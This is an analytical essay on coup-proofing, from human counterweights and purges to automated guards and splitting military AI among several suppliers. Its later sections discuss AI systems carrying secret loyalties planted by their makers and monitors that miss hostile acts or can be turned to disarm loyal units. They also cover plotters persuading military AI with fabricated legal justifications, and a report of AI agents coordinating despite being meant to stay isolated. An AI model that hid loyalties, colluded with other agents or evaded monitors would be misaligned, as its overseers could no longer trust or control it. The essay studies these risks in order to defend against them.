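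In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin finds that coups against rulers with counterweights are less likely to succeed, but that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, adds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war, although few attempts go that far. She compares the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 coup, which turned into a war.

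De Bruin considered two ways a counterweight might defeat a coup. It might stop plotters from coordinating, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. It might also give some soldiers a reason to fight, because a guard with special status knows that a new regime may disband it and cannot fully trust the plotters' promises. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that she looked for both in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found the second far more often. Sixteen cases are better evidence of how resistance happens than of how often it does.

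In a review of the book, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg wished that De Bruin had set out the costs, benefits and probabilities in formal notation. A simple version of the guards' choice looks like this. Let the plotters' chance of success be *q* if the guards stand aside and *q*′ if they fight. A successful coup costs the guards *k*, mainly their jobs and privileges, and fighting costs them *f* in danger and losses. They gain by fighting if

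(*q* − *q*′) × *k* > *f*

If fighting cuts the plotters' chances from 60% to 30%, *k* is 10 and *f* is 2, the guards gain an average of 3 by fighting and lose 2, so they fight. An ordinary battalion whose officers would keep their posts under the new regime might have a *k* of only 1. It would gain an average of 0.3 and still lose 2, so it stays in barracks. Counterbalancing works by making *k* large for one group of soldiers.

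The evidence that new forces provoke coups is weaker, because rulers do not create guards at random. A president who hears rumours of a plot is more likely both to build a new force and to face a coup the following year, which would make the force look like the cause. De Bruin concedes in her book that she has no evidence favouring her explanation over this one. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how dictators manage to split their forces without provoking the army, and builds on research suggesting that timing matters. If many dictators split their forces just after a failed coup, they do so when another attempt may be likely anyway.

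Reverse causation could also hide a benefit of counterweights. If the rulers in most danger build the most counterweights, they might face as many coup attempts as safer rulers do, but would have faced more without the counterweights.

Other researchers report that coup-proofing prevents coups. Powell (2017) cites seven studies that support this, but one is by De Bruin, who found fewer successful coups rather than fewer attempts. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied the Middle East and North Africa, found counterbalancing to be among the more effective measures, but argue that the best strategy depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers. Gutmann's own research led him to doubt that counterbalancing is a good way to prevent coups, and he would like to see De Bruin's result on coup success tested with other measures. The evidence that counterweights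 make coups fail is stronger than the evidence that they affect the number of attempts.

The kind of force seems to matter as well. When De Bruin separated the forces by type, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta of Mali, who built a militia, lost power in a coup, but so did Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard.

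### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

A presidential guard's job is to keep plotters from reaching the ruler, which is narrower than the job of other counterweights. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested how much that matters in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. He used news reports, biographies and histories to determine whether the plotters ever held the ruler, and took his data on guards from De Bruin. The table gives the probabilities his statistical models predict.

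| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Plotters capture the ruler, no presidential guard | 56% |
| Plotters capture the ruler, presidential guard in place | 28% |
| The same when a general leads the coup, no guard | 69% |
| The same when a general leads the coup, guard in place | 39% |
| Coup succeeds if plotters capture the ruler | 84% |
| Coup succeeds if they do not | 25% |

Plotters who capture a ruler can stop him from rallying anyone and can put him on television. Malian soldiers did this in 2020, when President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta announced his resignation at gunpoint and asked whether he really had a choice.

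Matthews contrasts two Asian coups. In November 1960 rebels in South Vietnam seized the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace. His aides appealed to two infantry divisions outside Saigon, which came to the rescue. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 men but no presidential guard. In August 1975 junior officers besieged the militia in its stations, so it could not protect him when a squad went to his house and killed him.

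A rough estimate from these figures is that a coup attempt has about a 58% chance of success without a guard (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) and about a 42% chance with one (0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25). If creating the guard also provoked more coups, the benefit would be canceled if the number of attempts rose by about 40%, from the historical rate of about 4% of country-years to about 5.5%.

The estimate assumes that guards affect a coup's outcome only by preventing the ruler's capture, and it probably overstates how much they help. Matthews left out coups that the guards themselves helped to plan, such as the one General Tchiani later led in Niger. Capture and success must also be linked partly because plotters who are already winning can catch the ruler more easily. Matthews partly allowed for this by controlling for coups led by generals.

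### Sudan's counterweight goes to war

Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan for thirty years, created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 out of militias that had fought for him in Darfur. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, had his own recruits and income, including money from gold. But when mass protests threatened Bashir in April 2019, the RSF helped the army remove him. In October 2021 Dagalo and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, together overthrew the civilian-led government that followed.

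The two men then quarrelled over how quickly the RSF should merge into the army. Dagalo wanted ten years, and the army wanted about two. Dagalo would have lost his independent force in a merger, which is a very large *k*. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023 and became a civil war. Each side accused the other of starting it. The RSF could keep fighting because it had the separate command, recruits and money that a counterweight needs.

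Both sides then acquired drones. The army's heavy use of Turkish and Iranian models helped it push the RSF out of much of Khartoum in late 2024 and 2025, according to the Africa Center's *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts*. By early 2025, the army had carried out more than 90% of all recorded drone strikes in the war. The center counted 484 drone strikes in Africa in 2024, 264 of them in Sudan.

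The RSF has no air force, but it obtained Chinese-made drones and Serbian models that the United Arab Emirates supplied. On 31 July 2024 two drones struck a graduation ceremony for army cadets in eastern Sudan. Burhan was attending and survived. From September the RSF sent swarms of drones against the Darfur city of El Fasher, which it captured in October 2025.

The evidence from Sudan concerns human forces with new equipment, but the drone strike on Burhan shows a gap in the protection that a palace guard offers. A guard on the ground can stop soldiers who come to arrest the ruler, but not a drone launched from far away. A drone can kill the ruler but cannot make him resign on camera, and the Africa Center points out that drones cannot occupy territory.

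### A guard made of machines

A president might replace a palace guard of 1,000 men with ground robots, fixed guns and drones that forty operators run from a bunker. The machines have nothing to lose, so *k* and *f* do not apply to them. They fire if they receive a valid order and otherwise do whatever their software prescribes. Whether the guard resists therefore depends on the command link, which consists of the operators, cables, radios and computers that carry the ruler's order to the machines, and the passwords that mark the order as genuine.

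This gives plotters a different problem to solve. Colonel Thi, one of the rebels in Saigon in 1960, had to outshoot Diem's guards or persuade them to stop. His successor could jam a radio, cut the power to the bunker, steal a password or recruit an engineer. The designers must decide in advance what the machines do when the link fails, and each choice leaves an opening:

| When the link fails, the machines | What the ruler gains | How plotters could exploit it |
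|---|---|---|
| Stop | They never fire without an order | Cut the link and walk in |
| Carry on with their last order | Jamming does not disarm them | Strike before the ruler has ordered them to defend the palace |
| Obey a deputy | They still have a commander | Capture or recruit the deputy |

Machines that keep following orders after they are cut off from command also endanger the ruler's allies. The two divisions that saved Diem wore the same uniform as many of the rebels, so a cut-off machine guard with orders to shoot at approaching troops might have fired on them.

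A machine guard controlled through a single link also depends entirely on that link holding. Suppose a human guard has ten companies, each with an independent 80% chance of fighting, and six are enough to hold the palace. At least six will fight about 97% of the time. A machine guard whose link holds 80% of the time will resist only 80% of the time. The human advantage shrinks if the companies take cues from one another, as soldiers do in a coup, and disappears if they all fight or all stand aside together. A ruler could try to give machines some of this independence by buying them from rival suppliers.

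Automated guards have other advantages for a ruler who fears a coup. Operators in a bunker face less danger than men at a gate, so they may resist a coup for a smaller reward. Few operators are needed, and a ruler could find forty among his relatives. Saddam Hussein's tribe, about 0.1% of Iraq's population, was too small to fill a division, so he had to admit outsiders as his guard grew and then needed another guard inside the first. A ruler with automated guards would still depend on engineers, whom he is less likely to find in his family.

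### While the new guard is being built

A machine guard takes months or years to buy, test and connect. During that time it cannot protect the ruler, but everyone whose position it threatens can see it coming. In the earlier example, a battalion commander who expects to lose something worth 0.4 because of the machines would join a coup with a 65% chance of success, when he would otherwise require 75%.

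The existing guards may lose the most from automation, and they are also the people best placed to seize the ruler. By many accounts, Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023 because Bazoum was about to dismiss him. A ruler who tells his bodyguards that robots will replace them next year gives the whole unit the same motive.

A cautious ruler could keep the human guards on full pay until the machines work, or retrain them as operators. He might place the new unit under the police, since De Bruin found no significant rise in coup attempts after the creation of militarized police. He could also build it in secret, but then it could not deter plotters, who wouldn't know it existed.

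An army's resentment of a parallel force might fade faster if that force is automated. Armies resent these forces partly because they see rival soldiers getting better pay and quicker promotion, as in Bangladesh, where the militia's funding came at the regular army's expense. Machines get neither, but they still take money from the army's budget, and officers might see them as a sign that their own jobs will go next.

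### Which findings should apply to machines

De Bruin's best-supported finding is that counterweights make coups more likely to fail. This should hold for a machine guard only while its command link is intact. Human guards resist because they would lose by a coup, and a ruler can make sure of this by paying them well. With machines, the same incentives need to work on the operators, engineers and holders of passwords. If these few people are loyal and the link is secure, resistance could be more certain than any human guard's. But if one of them helps the plotters, there may be no resistance at all, because the machines cannot fight on their own initiative.

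Counterweights have a weak effect on coordination among plotters, but this may not hold when the forces are automated. Plotters can often leave a human guard out of their plans and hope that it stands aside. Low morale would never make a machine guard stand aside, so they would need either someone with access to it or enough firepower to destroy it. That could make a plot harder to organise, or easier if a single engineer could provide the access.

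It is hard to predict whether machines would reduce the number of coup attempts. Officers could no longer hope that the guards would hesitate, which should discourage them. But Quinlivan's condition was that regular officers should take the parallel force seriously, and nobody will have seen the machines fight. Officers might attack anyway if they think the robots are for show or believe they have found a flaw. The rise in attempts after the creation of a new force seems likely to carry over to automated forces, at least if De Bruin is right that grievance causes it. The rise could be even larger if the new force replaces people instead of merely competing with them.

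The danger of civil war depends on who besides the ruler can command the machines. A guard that obeys only the ruler may have no one to fight for once he is dead or in exile, but if plotters capture him, they might force him to give up his codes. An automated force with its own commander, money and foreign supplier would be closer to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), and it could replace its losses without recruiting.

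## Several AI systems and suppliers as counterweights

An automated guard can fail all at once if it depends on a single command link or a single engineer. A government can reduce this risk by buying from several companies, so that someone who corrupts one company's software gains control of only part of the force. Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought recommend this as a defence against secret loyalties. Under what they call a "balance of production", no single supplier would provide enough autonomous weapons to carry out a coup.

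Davidson and his colleagues want manufacturers to rely on several AI companies, because buying from several manufacturers is not enough if they all use the same AI model. For example, if a drone maker and a robot maker both used one company's model to write their control software, that model could plant the same hidden loyalty in both products.

No army is known to have tried using several AI systems and suppliers as counterweights in autonomous weapons, so the case for it rests on argument, simple probability and experiments with other kinds of software. There is more direct evidence that suppliers have power over armed forces, because governments have already had disputes with their suppliers.

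### Splitting, voting and monitoring

A government could equip different units with machines from different suppliers. Supplier A's robots might guard the palace, supplier B's the broadcaster and supplier C's the airport. This is counterbalancing, with forces divided among companies instead of tribes or ministries. Each part of the force has its own software and signing keys, so a plotter who controls one part still faces the others.

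Alternatively, every machine could send each order to three AI systems from different suppliers before acting on it. Each system would check whether the order was genuine and lawful, and the machine would carry out the order only if at least two approved, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

One supplier's system could also monitor another's. It might compare a robot unit's actions with its orders, then alert an officer or shut the robots down if the two do not match. Davidson and his colleagues think this can work only while no AI company is far ahead of the rest.

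### How much three suppliers help

Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of compromising each of three suppliers, whether by running the company, working there or breaking in from outside, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71%, and the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the chance of at least two is 0.73%.

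A common-cause failure is a single fault or act that defeats several safeguards thought to be independent. For example, all three suppliers might rent computers from the same cloud company, and an intruder there could reach them all. If there is a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance that at least two suppliers are compromised rises from 0.725% to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or 1.7%.

| Compromised suppliers | One supplier | Three, independent | Three, with 1% common cause | Five, with 1% common cause |
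|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 23.4% |
| A majority | 5% | 0.73% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| All | 5% | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A 1% chance that a single cause leads to the capture of every supplier at once makes the capture of all three about 80 times as likely as it would be if each could only be captured independently. Adding two more suppliers barely helps, because the chance of total capture cannot fall below 1%.

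In the table, having three suppliers instead of one makes it far less likely that a plotter captures everything, but almost triples the chance that some armed force goes rogue. This fits De Bruin's findings that human counterweights make coups more likely to fail but also raise the risk of civil war. In Sudan, an armed force did go rogue when the Rapid Support Forces went to war with the army.

Dividing the army among several suppliers does not protect the palace. If supplier A's robots guard the president, the chance that his guard is compromised is still 5%, however many suppliers equip the rest of the army. The other units matter only after a compromised guard has acted. By then the plotters may already have captured the president, and capturing the ruler usually decides a coup. Even if contracts are divided fairly across the whole army, one company could control every machine near the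 capital.

Voting does protect the palace, but the designers have to decide how many approvals an order needs. With independent suppliers at 5% each, the risks are:

| Approvals needed out of three | Compromised systems can approve an unlawful order | Compromised systems can block a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Two | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Blocking is a serious danger because plotters may only need the guard to do nothing. If all three systems must approve an order to defend the palace, a plotter who has corrupted one of them can enter unopposed. A palace guard under attack also lacks the safe response that civilian engineers usually have when two programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, the system that moves the wing flaps disconnects, and the crew have backup procedures for landing. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals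 red.

The value of monitoring depends mainly on how often the monitor notices hostile acts. Suppose an honest monitor catches a hostile act 80% of the time, and that the monitor and the system it watches each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance of an undetected betrayal is then 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 1.2%. About four-fifths of that risk comes from honest monitors missing the act, and the rest from compromised monitors. A monitor that can shut machines down is also a target, because a plotter could use it to disarm loyal units. Davidson and his colleagues want a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on a neural network's judgement. This removes the AI from the decision but does not settle who should hold the switch.

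The 5% risk is only an illustration, and dividing the work among three companies could raise it. Each may spend less on security than one large contractor would, and foreign spies and disloyal employees would have more places to try. Even so, if the three fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote is safer than a single supplier at 5% as long as the risk at each company is below about 13.5%.

### Do separate programs make separate mistakes?

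Engineers made the same assumption about ordinary software in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, and the machine follows the majority. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions will rarely fail together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a simple anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

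Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and about half of the faults appeared in more than one version.

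Knight and Leveson had tested only one short program, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and they concluded that software that uses voting is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless. Defenders of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no feasible amount of testing could show that versions fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. An army would have the same trouble proving that its suppliers were independent.

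AI programmers make shared mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies, which produced 69 versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. According to Shape of Code, if the versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust, but the actual figures were 426, 424 and 424. Such similar totals suggest that the same few awkward cases caused failures in all three languages. These results matter directly to Forethought's proposal because it assumes that AI systems will write much of the software for future weapons.

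### Do rival AI models think alike?

Some military systems already include large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read orders, weigh evidence and give advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

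Newer measurements also show that AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. An error correlation of 0 means that two models' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models (the most capable available) from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better. The correlation within Google's Gemini family was 0.40, so using models from different companies did not reduce shared errors in this comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

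A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) turns such figures into a number of independent voters. If *n* voters have a correlation of γ with one another, their combined vote is about as steady as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.42, three voters are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4. With 0.77, three are worth 1.2. These are rough estimates, since correlations on test questions may differ from those on military orders.

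A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but on some of them the others outvoted it. A committee made up of copies of one model is worse still. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a vote of three was hardly better than asking once. Three copies of one supplier's model would therefore add almost no protection.

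None of these researchers studied weapons or betrayal. A chief executive who plants a hidden loyalty in his own company's model does not plant one in a rival's, so betrayals at different companies could be close to independent even if their models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more when a plotter tries to deceive honest systems. Davidson and his colleagues expect that a commander could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade military systems to support his coup. If rival models make the same mistakes, an argument that fools one is more likely to fool the others, and the 0.73% for a two-out-of-three vote would be much too low.

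Monitors have a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade one another, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A monitor might similarly accept an unlawful order that it would have obeyed itself.

Combining frontier models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can add variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. But the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, and more independent votes did not always produce the most accurate majority. An army could also use conventional software for some checks, such as whether a machine has left its permitted area, because checking a fixed boundary doesn't depend on a language model's reading of a legal argument.

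### What rival suppliers share

Companies that compete for the same contract often depend on the same suppliers. Most large AI developers train their models on chips from Nvidia or Google, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips for both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run much of the world's cloud computing. AI companies also collect much of the same public text from the internet, so anyone who planted harmful material there could reach several models at once. The probability of any of this is hard to estimate, and the 1% in the earlier calculation could be too low or too high.

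Armies also create common causes of failure themselves. If one office signs every supplier's updates, or one network carries all their orders, an intruder needs to compromise only that office or network to affect every system. A shared specification may be another common cause. People often suggest that it leads separate teams into the same mistakes, but Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests this, and Knight and Leveson thought the specification in their own experiment was not the cause.

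Separation can also break down once systems are running. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents from a single company had coordinated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

In a self-coup, AI systems from different suppliers can all fail together because they have the same customer. A president who wants machines that put his orders above the law can write that requirement into every contract, and honest suppliers may all deliver what he ordered. Having several suppliers would not prevent this unless some of them refused.

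### When a supplier refuses

A supplier's power to refuse an army depends on whether the army has other suppliers. When Elon Musk would not let Ukraine use Starlink off Crimea, Ukraine had no comparable satellite network. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had alternatives when a dispute arose with one of them.

The dispute with Anthropic began over the company's terms of use, which barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose. After talks broke down in February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies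 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

Anthropic challenged two versions of this label, which rested on different laws, and won one of the two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no back-door access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority did not accuse the company of bad intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does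 it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's technical power over Claude, the same kind of power that would let a supplier build in a secret loyalty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning could apply to many other suppliers of trained models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic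 as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters for coups because limits that a supplier states openly can protect the public from a ruler, while hidden ones may serve the supplier's own plot.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026), and on 18 November the government asked the full appeals court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two uses at the centre of the lawsuits.

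Davidson and his colleagues had hoped in 2025 that contracts would restrain governments, since a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service by itself. The dispute suggests this restraint is weaker than they hoped. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic and threaten its other business without rewriting its terms. Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Judge Lin rejected the punishment, but she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

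Having several suppliers helps protect a state against a disloyal company, but it can also help a ruler get around a company that refuses to support a self-coup. Suppose that each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing, independent of the others. A ruler with one supplier then has a 50% chance of being stopped. If he splits the force among three suppliers and needs only one of them, he is stopped only if all three refuse, which has a 12.5% chance. If each machine instead needs approval from two of the three suppliers' systems before it acts, the chance that he is stopped returns to 50%, and it rises to 87.5% if all three must approve.

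A ruler planning a self-coup would have to look early for a supplier that would not object. An army cannot easily replace its supplier overnight, as the Pentagon's continued use of Claude against Iran suggests.

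## Rotation, purges and loyalty vetting of officers

A government that no longer trusts a supplier can look for another. Rulers have long treated officers similarly, by moving them, dismissing them, or checking their loyalty before promoting them. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from human armies. A few reports describe software that judges the loyalty or honesty of officials, but the case for rotating software is purely theoretical.

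### Rotation

An officer who recruits others for a coup could be shot if one of them reports him, so he will usually approach only people he knows well. Rotation keeps officers from forming such ties.

Suppose again that a plot needs eight of the ten battalions around a capital. Commanders need two years in neighbouring garrisons to trust one another, and they change posts at different times. If a post lasts ten years, a commander has an 80% chance of having been there for at least two, and the chance that all eight have is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If a post lasts three years, these chances fall to 33% and 0.015%. But the chance that two particular commanders have both been there long enough is still 11%, so rotation protects much less against a small plot.

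In December 1973, Mao Zedong made the commanders of eight Chinese military regions exchange posts. They kept their rank but had to leave networks that some had spent many years building.

Rotation gives officers less reason to rebel than a purge does, because they keep their rank and pay. But it cannot undo friendships made at military academy or in past campaigns, and a transferred officer may end up with friends in several garrisons. Rotation also weakens an army in battle, because commanders keep leaving units they have just learned to lead. Evidence on how well rotation works by itself is scarce, partly because research on autocrats often lumps reshuffles together with purges, as Baturo and Olar point out.

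### When rulers dare to purge

A purge removes officers from power altogether. Some scholars count only cases that end in prison or death, while others include dismissals and demotions, according to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*.

Officers facing a purge may stage a coup first, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement. Within 17 hours it had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

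Why, then, do so many rulers get away with it? Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, answers with a model in two periods. Officers have a chance *p*₁ of overthrowing the ruler now, and would have a chance *p*₂ later if he left them alone. A purge of size *e* takes effect with a delay and cuts the later chance to *p*₂ / (1 + *e*). The officers can see the purge happening, so they compare their two chances and put up with it as long as

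*e* ≤ *p*₂ / *p*₁ − 1

Suppose that a coup by the officers would normally have a 50% chance of success, but they are so disorganised at the moment that the chance is only 20%. The ruler can purge until their future chance has also fallen to 20%, which makes *e* 1.5. If he purges further, they do better to strike at once. If their present chance is already 50%, even a small purge gives them a reason to strike. Rulers should therefore purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, although they need a purge most when it is high.

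Sudduth expects rulers to have an opportunity to purge officers just after a successful coup, when everyone has seen how many armed men support the new ruler. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but too few joined him, and Nimeiry had him executed.

Sudduth used news reports to record purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. The leaders purged officers in about 10% of their years in office. Compared with other leaders, those who had taken power in a coup began their rule with about a third of the odds of losing power in another coup and about three times the odds of purging officers. The difference in purges faded after about six years. It also appeared when Sudduth left out officers with ties to the previous government, so revenge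 on the old regime doesn't fully explain it.

The study relies on purges that reached the news and on reporters' accounts of why they happened. If it is right, though, it weakens the common argument that purges keep rulers in power. Rulers who survive after a purge may do so because they were already safe when they began it.

*To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have power of their own and are well connected to other elites. Rotation is meant to prevent such connections.

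### Why a ruler may want a less able deputy

After a purge, the ruler needs replacements whose loyalty he can't observe directly. Informers can report what officers say in private, but they gain by having something to report, and a careful plotter tells them nothing. Relatives usually have more to lose if the ruler falls, yet Hafez al-Assad's brother sent troops into Damascus, and Kim Jong-un of North Korea had his uncle executed. The ruler can also test officers over a longer period by promoting them in stages and watching how they carry out unpleasant orders.

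In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a ruler might deliberately promote mediocre people. In their model, an enemy tries to win over the dictator's deputy. An able deputy can better judge whether the enemy is strong enough to win, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him, even if he is no more ambitious or resentful than a mediocre one.

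Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Like the battalion commander in the earlier example, a deputy joins a coup only if he puts its chances above 75%. Four in ten of the enemies who approach him are strong enough to win. If he judges correctly with probability *a* whether an enemy is strong, then an enemy he thinks strong really is strong with probability

0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*))

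If a mediocre deputy judges an enemy's strength correctly 60% of the time, the formula gives a 50% chance that an enemy he thinks is strong really is. That is too low for him to risk betraying the ruler. For an able deputy who judges correctly 90% of the time, the chance is 86%, so he joins every enemy he thinks is strong. He betrays the ruler in 42% of all cases, and the ruler falls in 36% of all cases.

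The best deputy for the ruler is just under 82% accurate, the level at which the formula reaches 75%. If six in ten enemies are strong, the accuracy limit drops to 67%. Weak rulers therefore have to accept less accurate deputies, although they need accurate ones most. A safer deputy also gives the ruler worse advice, because the same deputy has to warn him of real threats.

Sonin called the work a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and wrote that such models are often useless for precise forecasts. Zakharov (2016) also finds a trade-off between loyalty and competence in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, by looking at what a subordinate could expect if he left the dictator's service. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes the problem worse. It reduces the threat to the ruler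 but raises what he would lose if he fell, so he cares even more about loyalty and makes worse decisions.

AI could upset the practice of choosing deputies for their poor judgement. If a mediocre deputy can ask a capable AI system how strong an enemy is, his own judgement matters much less. A ruler who chose a deputy because he was right only 60% of the time may find that the deputy is now right 90% of the time. Nobody has tested this, but it would give rulers a reason to control which AI systems their deputies consult.

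### China's purges since 2023

Xi Jinping has removed most of China's senior military command. The Central Military Commission, which he chairs, had seven members in 2022 and now has two. The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Defence minister Li Shangfu makes his last public appearance; the party expels him in June 2024 |
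| 17 October 2025 | The party expels He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, its head of political work |
| 24 January 2026 | Investigators open cases against Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff |
| 28 August 2026 | The legislature removes Zhang and Liu from the state commission |
| September 2026 | The party expels both men |
| 29 October 2026 | The party's Central Committee confirms 33 expulsions |

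Sixteen of the 33 came from the armed forces, according to the communiqué published by Xinhua, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026). By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies had already counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. The removals continued after the October meeting. In November the legislature accepted the resignations of four major generals, who had held posts in the navy, the Rocket Force, a provincial command and the armed police, according to Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026).

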